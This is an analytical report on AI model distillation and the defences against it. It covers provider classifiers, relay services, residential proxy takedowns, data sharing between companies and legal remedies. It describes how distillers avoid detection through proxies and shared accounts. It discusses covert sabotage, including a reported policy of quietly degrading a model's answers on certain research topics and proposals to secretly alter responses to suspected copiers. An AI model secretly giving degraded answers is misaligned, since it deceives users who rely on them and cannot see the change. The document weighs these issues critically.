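The best figures from real traffic come from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters reports in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that this is measured by the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract.

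The range is wide. If distillers had been extracting 100 million reasoning tokens a day, they would now be getting between 1 million and 10 million. The measure also covers only reasoning, and distillers could still train on Claude's final answers, finished code and other visible output. The token count therefore does not fully support Anthropic's claim that the rate of distillation fell by more than 90 per cent.

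In *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that Anthropic's new safeguards make it harder to probe Claude's protected reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks. Anthropic usually uses "proxy networks" to mean relay services. 杨 also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Anthropic compares the system's robustness with that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons, and says its false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent.

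The article doesn't say whether that rate refers to requests or accounts. If it refers to requests, a programmer whose coding tool sends 300 a day could have one wrongly flagged every three or four days. If it refers to accounts, fewer than one honest customer in a thousand would be flagged, but the consequences for each might be worse.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose distillers send 3 million requests on a day when other customers send 300 million, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of the distillers' requests while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 2.7 million requests correctly and 300,000 wrongly, so 90 per cent of its flags would be right. If the defence led distillers to cut their traffic by nine-tenths, the classifier would flag 270,000 requests correctly and still flag 300,000 wrongly, so more than half of its flags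 would be wrong. A provider that drives distillers away may therefore need to make its rules less strict.

Anthropic designed the defence, decided which accounts belonged to distillers and counted what they extracted. It also has a commercial interest in the result. The measured total would fall even if some distillers kept copying, as long as they used a method Anthropic didn't detect or accounts it hadn't linked to them. The 10-to-100-fold drop is large enough that the defence probably works against the methods distillers were using before. How much they still extract by other methods is less certain.

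OpenAI's figure has a different weakness:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measured | Success rate of test attacks | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted |
| Result | From 54 to 0.2 per cent | 10 to 100 times lower |
| What the measure can miss | Attacks outside the test | Distillers that Anthropic has not identified |

Each company could reduce the uncertainty by letting outside researchers attack its defences without telling them which methods the classifiers look for. Researchers could also buy access from relay services, as the CISPA team did, and check how much reasoning comes through.

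### Should providers secretly spoil the answers?

Blocking a request alerts the operator that the provider has noticed something. The agencies recommend that AI companies instead "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data they collect less useful.

A provider could change only the reasoning that accompanies an answer and leave the answer intact. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to alter reasoning so that it hinders copying without the copier noticing. A provider could also make the answers worse, which would do more damage to the copied model and to anyone else who relied on those answers.

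Anthropic had already had trouble with a hidden safeguard. It released Claude Fable 5 with a policy of limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). The model's system card described the policy, but Anthropic didn't notify users when it limited their requests. After a public outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It now visibly sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and gives API customers a reason for the refusal.

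That safeguard depended on the subject of a request, so it could affect a researcher who had no intention of copying Claude. The agencies propose altering answers based on suspicions about who is asking, so Anthropic's apology doesn't directly rule out their proposal. But Anthropic also said that users should be able to see what safeguards apply to them and why, and a customer who wrongly receives altered answers can't see either.

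Anthropic had explained its original choice by saying that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. The same reasoning supports the agencies' proposal, perhaps more strongly, because distillers are organised and persistent. However, the agencies also report that distillers already test answers for signs of countermeasures. Bad answers are easy to detect when they can be checked, for example by running a program. Alteration would work best on questions whose answers are hard to check, but honest users would also be least likely to notice it on those questions.

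Relay services increase the harm from secretly altered answers, because an account that carries distillation requests may also carry the work of a dozen strangers, who would all receive the altered answers. Some relay customers are scientists, as the CISPA study found, and their published results could be wrong without their knowing why. An honest customer who sees a refusal can complain or try again, but a hidden wrong answer could do much more harm and gives the customer no reason to appeal.

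Visible restrictions are easier to defend than secretly altered answers because they don't deceive customers. A provider can reduce what a distiller collects by summarising the reasoning for everyone and openly refusing suspicious requests. Secret alteration would be easier to justify if the provider had already attributed an account to a single company and knew that nobody else was using it, but it could then ban the account. Altering the answers would be better than a ban only if the operator was likely to replace a banned account quickly and unlikely to detect the change.

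### Comparing notes between companies

An operator can also spread a campaign across several AI providers. Suppose it runs ten accounts at each of three providers. The 30 accounts make 435 pairs, but each provider can compare only the 45 pairs among its own accounts. That leaves 300 pairs, more than two-thirds, that no provider can compare.

The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators correlate the activity they observe. This could reveal a campaign that switches routes after a ban, because its traffic would disappear from one company and soon appear at another. Cloud platforms are especially useful partners because they hold payment records that Anthropic does not. For example, customers who use Claude through Amazon pay Amazon, so Amazon has their payment records. TechInformed reports that Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies,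 cloud providers and the authorities.

Companies could do this without exchanging customers' prompts, by sharing card fingerprints (codes that identify a payment card without revealing its number), the addresses of relay servers, or wording that a campaign repeats. But if one company mistakenly labels a customer a distiller and the others trust the label, the customer could lose access to every leading model at once. Each company should therefore treat another's warning as a reason to check its own records, and should tell customers how to appeal.

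Cooperation between competitors also raises questions about their motives. In a commentary critical of American policy, Fudan University describes the companies' work through the Frontier Model Forum as part of a new round of technology controls on China. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify the antitrust rules. If Congress does, it could limit sharing to evidence of fraud, such as stolen cards and false identities, which would make it harder for the companies to use sharing against a legitimate rival.

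### Abuse that leaves no pattern

Relays mix many customers in one account, so a provider looking for one of them has to compare conversations, as Anthropic's Clio system does, and that requires the messages. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after responding. The provider can still run a classifier while it handles each request, and it still has payment and usage records. But if it discovers a campaign in October, it can't search those customers' September prompts for the same wording. Keeping all messages would make investigations easier, but it would harm companies that have good reasons to keep medical, legal or commercial information off other people's servers.

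The number of accounts in the operation matters even more. In the invented example, ten unrelated customers would almost certainly have matched on some exercises, so the absence of any match was strong evidence of one operator. With only two accounts, finding no match would have been very weak evidence, because two unrelated customers would average 1.2 matches and have none about 30 per cent of the time.

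Some of the most worrying uses are even smaller. The relay customer who used Claude to draft a grant application for research on dangerous viruses needed about an hour. When one person makes one request, the provider has no group of accounts to compare and can judge only the request and what it knows about the customer.

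## Do takedowns and laws shrink the supply?

Takedowns shrink individual residential proxy networks for months and sometimes permanently, but other networks soon replace much of what customers lose. The best-measured case is IPIDEA, which had more addresses in July 2026 than before Google acted against it in January. US government measures against reselling AI access are newer, and there is little evidence yet of their effect.

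### What seizing a domain does

Most takedowns target the domains that proxyware such as Popa uses to find its operator's servers. Once the authorities control a domain, devices running the proxyware can no longer reach the operator through it and stop relaying traffic. The proxyware is still installed, though, and it can start relaying again if it has another domain to contact or if another program on the device updates it.

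Some malware calculates new domain names from a formula, so seizing the old ones doesn't stop it for long. Lumen, an American network company that has taken part in several takedowns, disrupted the Ngioweb botnet in 2024 and reports that the botnet is running again with a new formula.

Google's action against Badbox 2.0 in June and July 2025, which included a lawsuit against the alleged operators, did not stop Popa, the proxyware that researchers later tied to NetNut. Popa had dozens of replacement domains within two weeks of losing its old ones, and Lumen still counted an average of nearly 1.5 million Popa addresses a day in 2026. There are no public counts of Badbox 2.0 as a whole from before and after the action, so the action may have cut off many devices unconnected to Popa.

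### IPIDEA's recovery

Google announced its action against IPIDEA in late January 2026. IPIDEA was then advertising more than 6.1 million addresses (The Hacker News, 2026) and selling them under 13 brands (Institute for Security and Technology). Google had seen more than 550 hacking groups use its exit nodes in a single week that month, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*). As a further reason for the action, Google said that IPIDEA's software kits had helped add devices to several botnets, including Badbox 2.0, and that criminals had then controlled those devices through IPIDEA's proxy software (Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network*, 2026).

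Google obtained court orders against the domains used to run and advertise the IPIDEA network, Lawfare reports. Google also identified more than 600 Android apps and more than 3,000 Windows programs that appeared to connect to IPIDEA. It could act against the Android apps itself, but the network's software development kits also worked on Windows, iOS and LG's webOS television system. Google depended on other companies to act on those platforms, so it gave those companies its technical findings.

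IPIDEA was back online within hours. Lumen, which can observe these networks because it carries a lot of internet traffic, found that IPIDEA had lost many of its public storefronts, about a third of its traffic and a quarter of its infected devices. The losses lasted for months. In late March the operators began to deploy new servers, and by mid-May they had moved most of the devices over. By early July the network was larger than before the action.

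Lumen now estimates that IPIDEA has close to 10 million addresses a day, roughly 6 million more than immediately after the takedown, which implies a low of about 4 million. If that low was a quarter below normal, IPIDEA had about 5.3 million addresses before January and has nearly doubled since. Some of the growth may be resale, because Lumen found links between IPIDEA and at least four other large services that survived the takedown.

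The action also affected networks that Google had not targeted:

| Network | What Lumen observed after January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Popa | Lost about 15 per cent of its addresses and never fully recovered |
| Jaguar | Shrank from February to May, then gained many devices around the time IPIDEA moved to its new servers |
| Kookeey | No loss |
| G3Proxy | Moved most of its control servers from the United States to Chinese addresses about a month later |

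Lumen thinks Jaguar shrank because the action disrupted how it spread its malware. If so, one takedown can hurt several networks that recruit devices through the same channels. G3Proxy's move suggests that takedowns can also have limited reach, since an American court order has little force over a server in China.

### NetNut and its owner

On 2 July 2026 the FBI and the IRS's criminal investigation division seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, with help from Google, Lumen and the non-profit Shadowserver. Google also disabled the accounts NetNut had used to control devices, saying this use broke its terms of service. Its security software, Play Protect, began warning Android users about apps containing NetNut's kits and disabling those apps.

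NetNut gained many customers after the action against IPIDEA, according to Benjamin Brundage of Synthient. He told Krebs (2026), in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, that the two services were about equal in daily traffic, quality, size and price per gigabyte. A customer who left IPIDEA in January could have bought much the same service from NetNut at a similar price. This is only one expert's comparison, but it is the best available evidence on prices. A regular price survey, like the one Cambridge researchers run for phone verification, would show more clearly whether takedowns make home connections more expensive.

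Google Threat Intelligence Group says the action reduced NetNut's pool of devices by millions. Google estimated that the network had at least 2 million devices, so a loss on that scale would be most of the known pool. But NetNut had other sources of devices. Lumen traced traffic from NetNut's customer gateways to about 250 Popa servers and to a separate group of 400 servers that helped run another botnet of nearly 400,000 addresses a day.

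The seizure was also incomplete at first. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the FBI's banner appeared on netnut.com while the company's main commercial site, netnut.io, stayed online. Some commentators thought the FBI had seized the wrong domain. Other experts replied that both domains belonged to the same operation, that seizing the second might take longer for jurisdictional reasons, and that the servers controlling the devices were already down.

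Alarum Technologies, NetNut's owner, suspended traffic through the affected services for several days while it investigated. It said no authority had formally contacted it or NetNut, according to Globes' *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe* (2026). Its share price fell by more than 70 per cent within days, leaving the company worth about 50 million shekels, down from a peak of more than 1.1 billion in 2024.

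Alarum has not recovered. By 25 November its value had fallen to about 26 million shekels, its chief executive, Shachar Daniel, was leaving, and it had still not published its second-quarter results (חביב ולדהורן, 2026, *מניית חברת התוכנה התרסקה ב-98%. עכשיו המנכ"ל עוזב*). Investors have also brought a class action in the United States, alleging that Alarum failed to disclose illegal activity at NetNut between March 2025 and July 2026, according to *Alarum Technologies, Ltd. (ALAR) Shareholders Who Lost Money Have Opportunity to Lead* (Law Offices of Frank R. Cruz, 2026). That notice is an advertisement for clients, and the allegations are unproven.

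### The XCPE TV boxes

On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google took legal action against the domains and servers behind it and ended its dealings with the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong. Google says Videostrong built a backdoor into the boxes and sold access to criminal affiliates, who installed their own software, some to rent out the owners' internet connections and others to commit advertising fraud.

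Google usually advises people to avoid this kind of malware by buying certified devices from reputable makers. The XCPE case weakens that advice. Google requires Android device makers to pass security tests, but Videostrong found a way to load its malware as soon as a customer first switched on a box. Google says it has since fixed that weakness. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, adds that the same malware turned up in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs.

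Google also expects the action to cut off at least 10 million other infected devices. This figure may not be firm. Google notes that Videostrong's affiliates each have other ways to distribute their software, and an affiliate that infected a device another way may not need Videostrong's servers to control it. Brundage, whose company took part, thinks even the 1.3 million is a very cautious count. The action is a month old, and IPIDEA took more than five months to pass its old size, so any lasting effect on XCPE's customers will not be clear until well into 2027.

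### Resale between networks

Operators that lose devices can resell a competitor's while they rebuild. Lumen describes how a company with a botnet of 500,000 devices can offer customers 5 million by reselling other companies' exit nodes. The company would lose only a tenth of the devices it offers if a takedown destroyed its entire botnet.

The Dutch police action against ASOCKS, another residential proxy service, had almost exactly this result. ASOCKS lost its botnet and has not rebuilt it, but it kept trading with almost no interruption. Immediately after the action, Lumen saw heavy traffic from ASOCKS servers to the gateways of two other services. The police had put the size of ASOCKS at 17 million addresses, while Lumen had counted between 100,000 and 200,000 infected devices on an average day. Both figures could be right if the police included addresses that ASOCKS resold.

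Resold addresses aren't always as good as the ones they replace. The service NSOCKS, which had relied on Ngioweb, struggled for six months after the 2024 action and began to resell NetNut's and IPIDEA's exit nodes. It warned customers that the new addresses might be of "worse quality". Customers who want an address in a particular city or one with a clean record may notice the difference, even if the total number of addresses stays the same.

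Lumen concludes that authorities need to act against several networks, their storefronts and their hosting companies at the same time. Google drew a similar lesson from IPIDEA. Lumen sells protection against these networks, so it has an interest in describing them as a continuing threat, but the ASOCKS case supports its argument. Repeated action against one network would achieve less. If each strike removed a quarter of a network's devices and the network recovered steadily over five months, striking it again after each full recovery would keep it only 12.5 per cent below full size on average.

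Coordinated action is difficult because the networks are in many countries. Chinese operators run about half of the malicious networks that Lumen tracks. Most of their services don't let customers use exit nodes in mainland China, which probably gives the Chinese authorities less reason to intervene. The remaining supply is also large. Lumen counts nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 networks and is confident that almost none of the owners joined willingly.

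### What enforcement can still achieve

The strongest reason for takedowns is that they protect households. An exit node can expose other devices on the home network, as Kimwolf's spread through IPIDEA showed, and can get its owner's traffic blocked. When Play Protect disables an app, the phone stops relaying strangers' traffic even if the operator finds replacements. But Play Protect doesn't cover uncertified TV boxes, and disabling one app only partly helps people whose devices carry several operators' proxyware, which Lumen says is common.

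Publicity can also change behaviour without a court order. After Synthient revealed how the Kimwolf botnet was spreading, dozens of residential proxy companies closed the gap that let it reach home networks, though resellers responded more slowly than the large companies. The botnet broke into smaller pieces, and network operators found its attacks much easier to manage.

Financial damage is also a deterrent, but mainly for companies with investors and a public name. Alarum lost most of its remaining value within days, before any court could rule on NetNut's conduct. The anonymous operators of a smaller botnet can open a new storefront under another name.

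An account pool needs few addresses, which is the main problem for AI companies. Alibaba's pool had nearly 5,000 accounts. Even at its low point of about 4 million addresses a day, IPIDEA would have had about 800 for each account. Alibaba's campaign of May to July 2026 came after the IPIDEA action, although Anthropic has not said who supplied the home connections. Takedowns might raise the price of addresses or make them less reliable, but they are very unlikely to leave a pool of this size without addresses.

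### Is renting out home connections legal?

The takedowns so far have concerned hidden software and criminal misuse. None has tested whether a company may rent out internet connections with the owner's real consent. Bright Data, Oxylabs and others operate openly and say they have this consent. Much of the legal uncertainty is about whose consent is required.

A device owner's consent doesn't settle whether others have a right to object. Lumen points out that internet providers' contracts often forbid customers to resell their bandwidth, so a user who agrees to join a proxy network may be breaking that contract without the provider's knowledge. When a phone with proxyware connects to a coffee shop's Wi-Fi, the shop's connection also carries strangers' traffic without the shop's consent.

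Proxyware can also be installed without consent further down the supply chain. Google named AppSalt (the Oxylabs business also known as Honeygain), NetNut, EarnFM, Traffmonetizer and several others among the proxyware that XCPE devices routinely downloaded. Its findings show that the companies' software reached infected devices, but not whether each company knew, since an affiliate could have installed it to earn a commission. Oxylabs says it accepts only approved apps, but it did not respond to Krebs's request for comment.

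Investors have valued the companies very differently. In October, shortly before Google's announcement, Oxylabs relaunched as Source after the private equity firm Warburg Pincus invested $130 million in a deal that reportedly valued the business at $3.6 billion. Alarum was by then worth a tiny fraction of that. The difference may reflect better sourcing at Oxylabs, but it also means that an FBI seizure affects a company's value far more than the discovery of its software on infected devices has so far.

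Lumen wants regulation that protects device owners and makes the trade less profitable, but leaves the details to lawmakers. The Institute for Security and Technology says many people in Washington have never heard of residential proxies. One possible rule would make a residential proxy company responsible for every installation it pays for, so it could no longer blame affiliates. Careful companies could comply by refusing installers they can't check. The rule would have little effect on companies outside the country that adopted it, unless app stores and shops also refused their products.

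### Prosecuting the resellers of AI access

In its April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share intelligence with American AI companies. This could help them link accounts that each company sees only in part, but it does not punish anyone.

Feldman and colleagues argue that relay services are already selling American models illegally and that Washington has the tools to go after them. Whether existing law is enough probably depends on how a reseller gets its accounts. Using stolen cards or stolen keys is a crime almost everywhere, and claiming start-up credit for a company that does not exist is a familiar kind of fraud. A reseller who honestly pays for a subscription and shares it with ten customers has broken the provider's terms, which is much harder to prosecute.

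Prosecutors also have to reach the people involved. The Beijing sellers Feldman and colleagues describe take payment in yuan through Chinese apps, which American courts can't easily reach. But their accounts and some of their servers are outside China. Team Cymru's cluster of 304 relays was on rented servers in the United States, where a court could order the hosting companies to hand over records or shut the servers down. Sellers also advertise on GitHub, an American site that could remove the ads without waiting for a conviction.

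Relay operators would find it harder than G3Proxy did to escape takedowns by moving their servers to China. G3Proxy's servers only have to reach infected devices, but a relay has to connect to an AI company from a country that the company serves. An operator who moved to China would need another server abroad or a residential proxy to make that connection. Seizures could therefore be a real obstacle for relay operators, though they might also give residential proxy companies more customers. Operators would still be easy to replace, since Qian found that new relays can appear within hours.

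China's authorities could do more than American ones. But the Ministry of State Security's warning about relay services concerned Chinese users' privacy and security, and there is no sign that the ministry would close relays to protect American companies.

The Commerce Department also introduced a new trade rule in November 2026, as Washington tightened Chinese companies' access to chips and AI models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. American AI companies were restricting the same developers at the same time, so the rule's effect will be difficult to separate from that of the companies' own defences.

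Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win the contest over distillation. The record of residential proxy networks gives that view some support, because both trades have many small suppliers and eager customers. But distillation has a weakness the proxy networks lack, because its large buyers are well-known companies with foreign offices, shareholders and products to sell abroad. They would find a penalty harder to escape than a relay operator would.

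A penalty would need a clear definition of the offence. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls American companies' training on the world's writing fair use, but calls Chinese companies' training on American models' outputs a malicious attack. This is a strong objection to a law banning training on another model's outputs. Such a law could also catch people who train on the outputs of models that anyone may download, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A law against false identities, stolen payment details and stolen keys would avoid the problem, since it would apply however the buyer used the outputs.

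### Lawful customers in Singapore

Some of the companies accused of distillation can buy American AI services legally. OpenAI and Google serve the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a US Defense Department list of companies that it alleges have links to the Chinese military, but the sales were lawful because American export controls covered mainland China and not Singapore. According to yam News's summary of the Financial Times report that revealed the sales in July, the rules blocked direct access to a few of the newest models, including GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but did not generally forbid companies with headquarters in China to buy advanced AI software. Alibaba is challenging its place on the list in court, which could complicate any future enforcement.

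A location-based restriction like OpenAI's can block access to a model from China, but it can't stop a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary from sending the model's answers to its parent. Anthropic's ownership rule covers the subsidiary too, but it gives the parent a reason to hide its identity with false accounts.

A provider that serves the subsidiary openly knows the customer's name, sees all of its usage in one place, and can close the account or sue if the customer breaks the ban on distillation. The provider has none of these advantages with fraudulent accounts. The published record of Alibaba's fake accounts concerns Claude, which Alibaba had no lawful way to buy, as one would expect if legal access reduced the need for fraud.

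The comparison is weak, however, because OpenAI and Google have published much less than Anthropic about the accounts they ban. The agencies' September advisory accused Alibaba and five other companies of distilling American models, including GPT and Gemini, so legal access may not have been enough. If lawmakers extended export controls to foreign subsidiaries, they would close the legal route at every American provider at once. Honest subsidiaries would lose a service they now pay for, and some of the others would probably turn to the relay market.
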